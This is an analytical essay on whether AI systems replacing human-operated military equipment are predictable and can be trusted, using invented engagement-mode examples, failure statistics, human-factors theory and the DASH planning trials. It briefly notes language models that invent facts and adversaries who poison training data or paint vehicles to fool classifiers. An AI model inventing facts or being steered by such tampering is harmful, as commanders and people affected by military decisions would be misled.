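# Predictability and trust when AI systems replace human-operated military equipment

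## What is replaced when an AI system takes over from a crew

Armed forces have begun to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that crews, pilots and staff officers used to do with equipment they knew well. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina et al., 2025) lists uses in command, intelligence, logistics, training and the control of uncrewed vehicles. A new system may be faster or more accurate than the people it replaces, but its users may be less able to predict when it will fail. A commander who cannot predict a system's failures has little basis for deciding whether to rely on it.

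### The incumbent system

An incumbent system is the human-operated equipment that the AI system would replace, together with its crew, training and procedures. A surface-to-air missile battery, for example, includes a radar, launchers, operators who have rehearsed the same drills for years, and an officer who is accountable for the order to fire. The crew also has knowledge about faults, such as which weather puts false tracks on the screen and which aircraft tend to answer an identification signal late. Some of that knowledge is in manuals, but the rest is known only to people who have served on the equipment and is lost when they leave.

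Few commanders could explain the inner workings of their present weapons. Marijan (2025) concedes this in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, but observes that commanders generally do know how those weapons will perform in various conditions. Such knowledge is easy to overrate, because crews tire, panic and misread displays, and they committed friendly fire (mistaken attacks on their own side) long before they used software. Crews and AI systems are both fallible, but militaries have had decades to observe how crews fail.

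Removing an operator also shifts decisions to other people. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied autonomous weapons since 2013. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises that work and describes human control over force as a chain of political leaders, developers, commanders, advisers and operators, with many critical decisions made well before anyone activates a weapon. When software replaces the operator, whoever set its thresholds months earlier has already made part of the judgement that the operator used to make at the time.

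### Four replacements

An air-defence operator watches radar tracks, compares each with flight plans and identification signals, and tells an officer whether it looks hostile. In an automatic engagement mode, software classifies the tracks and launches interceptors unless the operator stops it. Such modes have existed for decades. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries that relied heavily on automation shot down friendly aircraft.

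A fighter pilot flies one aircraft and operates its weapons. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets intended to accompany crewed fighters. A human gives one of these jets a task, such as searching a block of sky, and software flies it.

A planning staff spends hours or days turning a commander's aim into courses of action, which are proposed tactical plans that assign forces, weapons, routes and timing. A course-of-action generator quickly produces several of these and ranks them. No unit moves until a person picks a plan, so at least one person has to miss a mistake before it does any harm.

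An autonomous boat uses sensors and recognition software to replace a helmsman, who steers by sight, radar, chart and the rules for avoiding collisions. It sometimes operates beyond the reach of a dependable radio link. UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground and Maritime Systems* (2023) uses "autonomy" only for AI in a vehicle's navigation and object identification, and treats the rules-based automation behind its weapons separately. The same boat can carry both kinds of software, and what a crew learns about one may be of little use in understanding the other.

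By late 2026 replacement in the US forces was still partial. Steckler (2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*) found mostly narrow tools that helped people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, including for the airstrikes in Iran, and drones that still needed considerable piloting. The Air Force cleared its first uncrewed fighters for production in June (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*), and by September it planned a fleet of at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Steckler expects that using autonomous drones to full effect would require the services to redesign doctrine, force structures, training and supply, which are parts of the existing system that buying new equipment does not replace.

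### Capability, reliability, predictability, understandability

Capability is how well a system performs a task under stated conditions, either on average or at its best. Reliability is how often it performs as intended under stated conditions. An uncrewed jet that outflew every human opponent in a simulator but had to abandon one sortie in five would have high capability and mediocre reliability.

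Predictability is how well a user or tester can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation, including how it will fail. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons, distinguishes predictability from reliability, which measures how often a system fails.

Equally reliable systems can differ greatly in predictability. In an invented example, two automatic engagement modes each classify 1,000 tracks and get 980 right, so both are 98 per cent reliable. All 20 of mode A's errors fall among the 40 tracks of low-flying helicopters. Mode B's errors are scattered, and nobody has found a pattern in them. A commander using mode A can order the crew to handle low-flying helicopters by hand and leave the other 960 tracks to the software, which made no mistakes on them. With mode B, the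 commander can only accept the 20 errors or have people check all 1,000 tracks.

A hypothetical mode C gets 990 right, and its ten errors are scattered. It is more reliable than mode A, but mode A plus a crew makes fewer errors overall if the crew misjudges fewer than ten of the 40 helicopters. This advantage also requires the crew to recognise a low helicopter in time and the pattern in mode A's errors to still hold next month.

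A system can also be predictable but perform poorly. An old autopilot that only holds a compass heading will run into anything in its path. The crew knows this, so they post a lookout.

Understandability is how far a person can grasp why a system did what it did. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) discusses it together with predictability and says that an AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can follow. According to Marijan's account of the study, Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to the engineers' word "explainability" because it covers both the user's capacity to understand and the technical facts, and because it does not suggest that the machine is an agent. The study also distinguishes two senses of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it behaves as its testing or training data would lead one to expect,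 and operationally predictable if the people using it can anticipate its actions. An autonomous boat might be predictable in the technical sense but not the operational one because its new crew never saw the trial results.

The ICRC makes a different distinction, between knowing how a system works and knowing what outcome it will produce. Knowing how it works is close to what Holland Michel means by understandability. A person can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A helmsman who has used an autopilot for years may know what it will do without knowing why. An engineer may know every rule in a program but still be unable to predict the outcome, because it also depends on the inputs the program receives at sea.

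Spazian and colleagues stress that a system's predictability and understandability vary with its surroundings and with the user's capacity to understand it. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that has performed well in Ukraine and is then used in a desert. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. The software is the same, but its record in Ukraine is weaker evidence of what it will do in the desert.

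An AI system's output can be correct and still surprise the people who depend on it. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do, and applies it to right and wrong outputs alike. If a generator proposed a sound plan that a neighbouring unit had no reason to expect, that unit would be just as unready as if the plan were bad. Still, a staff uses a generator partly to get plans it would not have expected. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues more generally that full predictability is not always desirable, since part of the promise of AI lies in original outputs. Planners can welcome an unexpected route across a river, but they need to know beforehand whether the software has checked that the bridge will bear a tank.

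### What is known beforehand about three kinds of software

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the term "military AI" covers so many systems that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. For predictability, the most important difference between these systems is how their software came to behave as it does.

With hand-written automation, engineers write the rules, for example that a track counts as hostile if it approaches above a certain speed and gives no friendly identification signal. Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems of this kind to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Someone reading the code can work out how the system will respond to any input the rules describe, but not which inputs it will encounter or how thousands of rules will interact when an input is unusual. The ICRC holds that all autonomous systems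 are unpredictable to some degree because the environment triggers their actions.

With a learned model, engineers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match them, without anyone writing a rule for "tank". Testers can measure an error rate beforehand on images like those used in training, but they usually cannot predict which new image will cause an error. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in an input may produce chaotic changes in the output. With hand-written rules, an engineer can read the rules and reason about a case that no one has run, and this is the real difference between the two kinds of software. Many trained models are also deterministic, in that the same input gives the same output, and testers cannot try every condition in any program of real size, though the framework's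 contrast between learned models and deterministic software implies that they can. The ICRC says that image-recognition models make mistakes a human never would, so a commander's sense of what is easy to confuse is a poor guide to their errors.

General-purpose language models are trained on vast amounts of text and will attempt almost any task a user can put into words. A staff may use the same model to summarise reports and to draft courses of action. Less is known beforehand about how these models will behave than about any other kind of replacement system, because the developer may never have tested the particular job a staff gives them and because a change of wording can change the answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes models that invent facts and find patterns where none exist, particularly in long exchanges and unfamiliar operational conditions. It calls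 unpredictability inherent in language models but accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce it. A staff that uses a language model has to repeat the evaluation when the supplier changes the model.

Real products combine all three. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir, in which learned models pick out vehicles and structures in imagery, user-written rules trigger notifications, and a language interface accepts questions in plain English. The most opaque component may set the limit on what a user can foresee. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers an opaque recognition system placed inside a weapon that selects and engages targets, where an identification error that an analyst might have caught can become a mistaken attack.

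### Supervision and trust

Armed forces commonly answer such worries by keeping a person involved. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when a commander chooses among plans the system has generated. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, as in an automatic engagement mode. According to the ICRC, an operator on the loop must know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a working means of doing so. An air-defence operator may not have enough time, and the supervisor of a boat cannot intervene if the radio link has dropped.

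Even with all three in place, the ICRC does not think supervision solves the problem. One of its reasons is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt. For example, an operator might see a flight plan that identifies a track as an airliner and still accept the system's label of "hostile".

The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how dependable a system is in a given situation. Marijan warns in *Trust by Design?* that too much trust leads to overreliance. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) attributes both over-reliance and under-reliance to misunderstanding a system's limits. Calibration therefore requires some predictability. An operator of mode A can rely on it for jets and doubt it for helicopters. An operator of mode B can at best trust every output 98 per cent, which does not help in judging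 the current track.

### Why commanders trust crews

Commanders seldom state their reasons for trusting human crews because the reasons are so familiar. One is rank, which shows that an institution has watched a person for years and will punish that person for negligence. An AI system has no rank, and Spazian and colleagues record that the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. A testing authority can approve a version of the software, and its officials can answer for the approval, but the software itself cannot be punished.

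A crew's training record has a closer counterpart in an AI system's test record, which may be more extensive. Testers can run a classifier on a million recorded tracks, while a missile crew may fire very few live rounds. But a commander can draw on a lifetime's knowledge of people to interpret a crew's record. An operator who handles jets and helicopters well will probably cope with an aircraft type she has never seen. Nobody has comparable grounds for expecting this of a learned model. The test record also applies only to the version tested. Marijan warns that updates can change a system's behaviour in ways that are not immediately apparent.

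Shared doctrine lets a commander guess what a subordinate will do in situations the orders don't cover, because both learned the same principles. Engineers can build rules of engagement into software, but those rules cover only the situations their writers anticipated. Even if a language model quotes doctrine accurately, that is only weak evidence that its plans will follow it.

A commander can also ask a human operator why they think a track is hostile, and hear any hesitation in the reply. In 2019 the ICRC objected that many machine-learning systems offer no explanations for their outputs. Systems with language interfaces can now offer them, but a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the output. Marijan notes that many technical methods of explanation only approximate the model they explain, and that some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". People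 also misreport their own reasons, but commanders have long practice in allowing for that.

People disagree about how much the loss of this last ground matters. Marijan discusses a 2024 argument by Nathan Wood, the lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, that a commander does not need to be able to explain a system, only to know when it will and will not function correctly. Marijan also quotes an Israeli colonel with a similar view, who is sometimes satisfied with being able to trace and monitor the critical steps. Marijan replies that investigators need some explanation afterwards to tell a malfunction from a crime. That is right about investigations, but it does not refute Wood's claim about use. Wood's condition is hard to meet, however. With mode B, no one knows when the system will fail, and an explanation of how the software reaches its labels might be the only way to find out.

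In a further UNIDIR report, on data problems in autonomous systems, Holland Michel described their failure modes as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Taken literally, that would make Wood's condition impossible to meet. But the ICRC, though wary of these weapons, accepts that limits on the task, area, duration and environment can make the consequences of using them more predictable. For example, an autonomous boat that stays in a charted bay for two hours of daylight has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly than the same boat in a crowded strait at night.

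## Why greater capability need not mean greater predictability

Restricting a system's task and surroundings guards against failures that somebody has foreseen. Taddeo and colleagues argue that developers and users cannot foresee every failure, and they call this the "predictability problem". So many steps go into designing, building and deploying an AI system that nobody can account for every source of error or every behaviour that may emerge. Even a system with no detectable design error could, once in service, produce unforeseeable results that are formally correct but unwanted.

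Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong* describes a case in which engineers write a rule that marks any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. Airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military installations, so the software follows its rule and puts a red cursor on an airliner. The article concludes that only people fail, not AI systems. That may be right about legal responsibility, but it doesn't help a crew, which needs to know beforehand that the software can mark airliners as threats. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* likewise puts anticipating a failure ahead of explaining it afterwards.

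As described so far, the predictability problem applies to any complicated equipment, including a crewed missile battery, because nobody can list every way it will go wrong. Replacing the crew makes the problem worse only if the machine's unforeseen failures are more common, more damaging or harder to learn from, and that needs a separate argument. Taddeo and colleagues treat the problem as a risk to manage. They would adapt the industrial safety principle that an operator should reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practical, and they would tolerate less risk where the decision has graver effects.

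### What accuracy does for prediction

A more accurate system is in one sense easier to predict. If it is right 99 times in 100, someone who always predicts a right answer will be wrong only once. Greater capability lowers predictability only if something else changes with it, for example if the system's remaining failures no longer follow a pattern or if users give it harder tasks.

In the earlier invented example, engagement mode A makes 20 errors in 1,000 aircraft tracks, all among 40 low-flying helicopters. Mode C makes 10, scattered across the tracks. A force that replaces A with C halves its errors but no longer knows where to expect them.

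The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, would not show this loss. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. For mode A, a well-informed commander would give each helicopter a 50 per cent chance and every other track 100 per cent, and would score 40 × 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.0100. For mode C, the commander could only give every track 99 per cent, and would score 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The scores are practically equal because C's higher accuracy offsets the lack of a pattern in its failures. Discrimination, which is whether forecasts are higher for successes than for failures, is close to perfect for A and no better than chance for C.

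In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched their actual success rate. Discrimination, the degree to which confidence is higher for successes than for failures, had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

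The same team ran every task five times. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which gives 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but just rewording the instruction changed the results of many. Over two years, accuracy rose rapidly while reliability improved only slightly. None of the tasks was military, and the team used a single agent design for each set of tasks. The results are more relevant to a course-of-action generator built on a language model than to a radar classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input.

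In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the same mistake each time or a different one. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias, which measures the consistent part of the mistake, and variance, which measures the scatter between runs. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models in one family had a smaller share of variance on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest was noisy.

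Variance can fall even as it makes up a larger share of a model's error. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20, of which 30 per cent is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 50 per cent is variance. Variance is slightly lower in the large model, at 0.05 rather than 0.06. Most of the improvement is in habitual mistakes, which a staff could have learned to expect. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers reduces variance. A staff can quickly run a generator ten times and compare the plans, which it could not do with ten separate human staffs.

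### Sources of uncertainty

The most familiar source of unpredictability is distribution shift, the difference between test conditions and conditions of use. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of target-recognition software that excels in clear weather but fails in fog. Human lookouts also do badly in fog, but they can see that it is foggy, whereas software may label a blurred shape as confidently as a sharp one. Training on more varied images will widen the range of conditions in which the software works, and engineers can measure some kinds of shift, but users cannot infer the limits of that range from better performance within it. In *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, from the Australian defence science organisation, Reid makes the theoretical point that more data reliably gives more information about a process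 only if whatever generates the data stays the same, and in war it seldom does.

Opacity matters because a system can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether test results can justify using a system that might be doing so. For instance, a classifier that had learned to recognise missile launchers by the cleared ground around them would pass every test that used pictures of prepared sites.

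*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) uses weapons long in service to support the view that users can manage without explanations. Anti-radiation missiles home on radar emissions, and close-in defence guns select targets mainly by speed and heading. These weapons have no AI that needs explaining, and users can predict their behaviour from a few clear parameters. Wood compares more opaque systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers anticipate behaviour that they cannot fully explain. The comparison is fair, but it depends on a handler working with the same dog for years, and Wood accordingly asks for well-established, close-knit teams of people and machines. Opacity does the most harm when users have had little time with the system or testing was narrow.

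Systems also affect each other. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) warns that even access to the source code may not be enough to predict an AI agent, because agents continue to show novel behaviour when they interact with the world and with other agents. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists harmful behaviour that arises when several AI systems interact after separate teams developed and tested each in isolation. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and testing each system alone does not show how any pair will interact.

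Reid stresses that a fully deterministic system can be unpredictable. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) doubles a small error on average at each step, so a starting value known to one part in a million is useless for prediction after about 20 steps. Two uncrewed jets that react to each other's manoeuvres could behave this way. Engineers usually design flight controls to damp small disturbances, which may prevent this, but someone has to check that the damping still works when the two jets' programs interact.

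Because an enemy chooses the inputs, a classifier's 1 per cent error rate on ordinary images is a poor guide to its error rate on images of vehicles that an opponent has painted to fool it. Opponents may also tamper with the data used for training and testing. People fall for deception too, and Reid sees a belief in certainty as the basis of military deception in general. But crews differ, so a decoy that fools one may not fool the next, whereas a decoy that fools one copy of a program will probably fool the others until somebody changes the program. Whatever lets the owner foresee a system's behaviour may also let the enemy foresee it, so a force that knows its software misjudges low helicopters has to keep that weakness secret.

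Software updates change a system whose behavior the crew has learned. A new version may remove errors the crew knows about and add others that nobody has found yet. Crews also change as people are posted in and out, but usually only a few leave at a time, and experienced members teach the new ones. Updates connect capability to predictability more directly than the other sources of unpredictability do. If a supplier improves a program every month, no version is in service for more than a month, and a commander may have to choose between an inferior version with known faults and a better one with unknown faults.

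### When every copy fails together

An average failure rate does not show whether failures happen separately or together. Suppose that 100 crews each have a 2 per cent chance of failing on a given day, independently. The mean number of failures that day is 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the variance is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance, or 1.4.

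Suppose that 100 identical machines never fail individually, but that each day there is a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault that stops all of them, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The mean number of failures per day is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The variance is 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99, so the standard deviation is about 10. On average the machines fail half as often as the crews, but the standard deviation is seven times as large.

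On most days the machines are easier to predict than the crews. A commander who forecasts no machine failures tomorrow will be right 99 times in 100, while the best single forecast for the crews, two failures, will be right only about 27 per cent of the time. But there is a 1 in 100 chance that all the machines fail on the same day, whereas the chance that ten or more crews do is about 1 in 29,000. Over a year of daily use, the commander should expect to lose the whole machine fleet three or four times. Reid argues that for autonomous systems generally, a good average is irrelevant if the owner cannot withstand the consequences of failure.

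Real crews' failures are correlated, because crews share instructors, doctrine and weather. If each of n crews has a chance p of failing, and the failures of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. A correlation of 0.05 raises the crews' standard deviation from 1.4 to 3.4, and it would take a correlation of 0.5 to match the machines' standard deviation. A force could also limit the faults its machines share by buying two independently written programs and putting each in 50 machines. If each program carried the same 1 per cent risk, the standard deviation would fall to 7 and the chance of losing the whole fleet to 1 in 10,000. However, the chance of losing at least half the fleet on a given day would rise to about 2 per cent, and the force would have two programs to test and maintain.

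Civilian fleets have already had such failures. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the police suspected a system failure. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide.

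The shared weakness may lie outside the driving software. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies came late and some cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking others.

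An armed force that gives a few supervisors many uncrewed vehicles could run short of supervisors when the vehicles need more help than usual. If 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help per hour, about 17 supervisors are busy at any time. If jamming raises that to ten minutes per hour, the force needs about 170.

The US Navy's uncrewed boats had another shared dependence, on the Starlink satellite network. An outage in August 2025 left two dozen of them adrift off California for almost an hour during a test, according to the Reuters report *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (Marine Link, 2026). The boats' software was not at fault, and crewed boats could have kept steering. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of such a widely available network were worth the vulnerability. These incidents show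 that common-mode failures happen, but they don't provide a daily rate to replace the 1 per cent in the example.

### The work left to people

Armed forces often keep an operator to handle whatever the machine cannot. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns industrial plants and includes some examples from aircraft cockpits, explains why this is harder than it looks. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

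Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After months of watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, just when something unusual is happening and skill is most needed. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over a missile battery in seconds can't do that. Early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

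Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for an operator to check a computer that has replaced human judgement because it judges better, since the operator has no good standard to check it against. That seems right for a missile engagement but is too strong for a battle plan, which can be much easier to check than to invent. A staff officer who could never have found a route in ten seconds can still look up whether the bridge on it will carry a tank. But checking takes effort, and Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer help because operators still made the decisions themselves and the checking added to their work.

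Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until the fault is out of control. This advice conflicts with much of the later thinking about AI. Engineers usually want a system to degrade gracefully, and Rabanser and colleagues count this as part of robustness. A boat that corrects for a damaged rudder without alerting its supervisor may travel further than one that stops and sounds an alarm, but the supervisor will learn of the damage later.

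The broader human-factors argument is that replacing a person with a machine also changes the work of the people who remain. Schraagen (2024) describes a study of technicians who diagnosed faults using an expert system, a program of hand-written rules. They had to fill in vague instructions, guess the program's goal, and correct it when it went off track, none of which had been part of the job before. RUSI's *Trust in AI* concludes that bringing in a new technology effectively means rethinking how people's work is organised.

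Better machines aggravate the problem, because operators get less practice when a system needs help less often. Bainbridge observes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. A better machine can still improve results, but by less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a machine misjudges 5 per cent of tracks and a practised operator catches four errors in five, so that 1 per cent get through. A better machine misjudges only 1 per cent, but its operator is out of practice and catches one error in five, so that 0.8 per cent get through. A force that had counted on a fivefold improvement, because the machine makes one-fifth as many errors, would be badly surprised. Simulator practice can restore some of the operator's skill, though Bainbridge points out that trainers cannot simulate unknown faults.

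### Normal accidents and high reliability

While Bainbridge was concerned with the operator, the sociologist Charles Perrow looked at the whole organisation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His theory grew out of a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that small failures are inevitable in complex systems, and that two properties occasionally let them spread until they bring the system down. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. The other is tight coupling, which means that a process must finish within a certain time once it has begun, as AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* explains. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision. Perrow regards serious accidents as normal in systems with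 both properties, and suggests that such a system perhaps should not exist if it could also cause a catastrophe.

The theory helps to classify the military replacements. A course-of-action generator may be very complex, but its plan is not carried out until a person approves it. An autonomous boat on open water can usually stop. Automatic air defence must act within minutes or seconds, and its classifications depend on radars, data links and other batteries. Militaries often buy such systems for their speed, but this capability leaves people less time to interrupt a mistake, so an error they used to catch can become an accident.

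Perrow's properties also require conflicting kinds of management. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, unpredictable interactions require operators who can act promptly on their own, while tight coupling requires central control. High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations manage both. They cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where hazardous, fast-moving operations have few serious accidents. They credit constant training, spare capacity, prompt reporting of small errors, and a willingness to let whoever knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

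Not all of these safeguards carry over to software. A second crew can catch the first crew's mistakes, but a second copy of the same program will make the same mistakes as the first. A junior sailor who sees something odd can stop flight operations, but a classifier can do nothing comparable unless engineers have built in a way for it to flag uncertain cases. Reporting small errors, however, is easier with a machine that records everything.

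Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow gives no rate at which normal accidents should occur, so an accident seems to confirm his theory, but ten years without one do not refute it. High-reliability theorists studied organisations that had not yet had a disaster, and those organisations may have been skilful or lucky. Perrow and the high-reliability theorists also say less about how engineers wrote the software, though the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces several military accidents to it.

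### The case for the machine

People are a poor standard of predictability. They tire, panic, lose concentration after half an hour and differ from one another, and even an excellent gunner may be dangerous after two nights without sleep. *Why humans can't trust AI* (Bailey, 2023) argues that people are largely predictable to each other because they share human experience. An officer can therefore guess that a frightened crew may fire too early, but not which crew will do so or when. A program doesn't get frightened, and every copy of a version has the same strengths and faults, so what testers learn from one applies to all. After an error, engineers can inspect the record, run the same inputs again, correct the fault and send the correction to the whole fleet, as Waymo began doing soon after the San Francisco blackout. Retraining a hundred crews takes far longer, and some people will forget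 what they learned.

Driverless cars provide the largest body of evidence for this view. By June 2026 Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The breakdown by city is more relevant to predictability than the totals. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while the driverless cars had from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varied more than threefold between cities and the driverless rate less than twofold, so predicting one city's rate from another's would have worked better for the driverless cars. The driverless cars' injury crashes also followed a pattern, with nearly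 half being front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, although it used crash reports that the US government requires and lets others download the data. Differences in how often people report crashes to the police could explain some of the variation between cities. For military purposes, the larger doubt is that Waymo chose the cities, and nobody there was systematically trying to deceive the cars. Crash rates also leave out what happened during the blackout, because a stationary car blocking an ambulance has not crashed. A fleet can therefore be far safer than human drivers on average and still stop all at once.

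Replay and correction have limits too. Boothby accepts that people err, probably more often as the pace of war increases, but argues that others can identify, understand and learn from human errors, whereas it may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong with an AI. Boothby underrates software in one respect, because a recorded input is better evidence than a shaken operator's memory. But a replay shows what the system did, and if the system uses a learned model, the reason may stay obscure. A language model may not even produce the same output when the input is replayed. Rabanser and colleagues removed deliberate randomness wherever the models' settings allowed it, but still expected runs to vary because of rounding and the load on the supplier's servers. A force can rely on exact repetition only when it runs the software itself, in a fixed version on known hardware.

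### Observations that would favour each side

Users' forecasts would be the most direct evidence of whether systems become less predictable as they become more capable. Before trialling each version, operators could write down which cases they expect it to get wrong. If they could still pick out the failures as accuracy rose, greater capability would not be making the system less predictable to them. If their forecasts fell to the level of mode C, where every case looks alike, the pessimists would be right even though the system was making fewer errors.

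A force could test for common-mode failure by comparing the day-to-day variance in the number of failures with np(1 − p), the variance expected if n systems failed independently, each with a daily probability p. If the ratio of observed to expected variance rose as the fleet grew, that would be evidence of shared faults, while a ratio that stayed near 1 would be evidence against them. A short record without a shared fault is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because a fleet with a 1 per cent daily chance of one has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 days without it happening.

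Engineers can check an update by running the old test cases on the new version and counting those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If there are few, crews can keep most of what they have learned about the system. Bainbridge's argument would be stronger if operators of the most dependable systems performed worst when they had to take over, and weaker if modest simulator practice closed the gap with other operators.

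Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory disagree about how far good management can prevent accidents. Serious accidents in well-trained units that report small errors promptly would support Perrow, especially if investigators found that each component had worked as designed. High-reliability theory would gain support if accidents fell steadily after training and reporting improved, in a system that remained at least as complex and fast as before.

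## Trials that compare AI systems with human crews and planners

An armed force can give people and software the same task and compare the results before it replaces a crew or a planning staff. The US Air Force did this with planning software three times in 2025. It has also let AI systems fly a modified F-16 fighter. Academic researchers have run language models through the same simulated crisis dozens of times. These trials are good evidence that the software is fast and some evidence that it does the task well. They provide much less evidence about whether a user could have foreseen its mistakes.

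### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its planning experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software developers worked in Las Vegas with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, and built tools for one part of the managers' job.

DASH-1, held in April 2025, was about deciding which actions, from attack to rescue or resupply, are possible, permitted and desirable when something appears on the battlefield. Four companies and a military software team took part, along with US and Canadian battle managers. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their usual tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with new software that the developers had written in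 about a week. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people had managed alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with theirs.

Because the battle managers always worked unaided first, practice may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an older US Army experiment in which two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, did the same planning tasks, one team by hand and the other with software. The experimenters had worried that the software would make planning formulaic, but found no evidence that it did. With only one team on each side, however, nobody could separate the effect of the software from the differences between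 the officers. Having half the crews use the software first and the other half use it second would have dealt with both problems.

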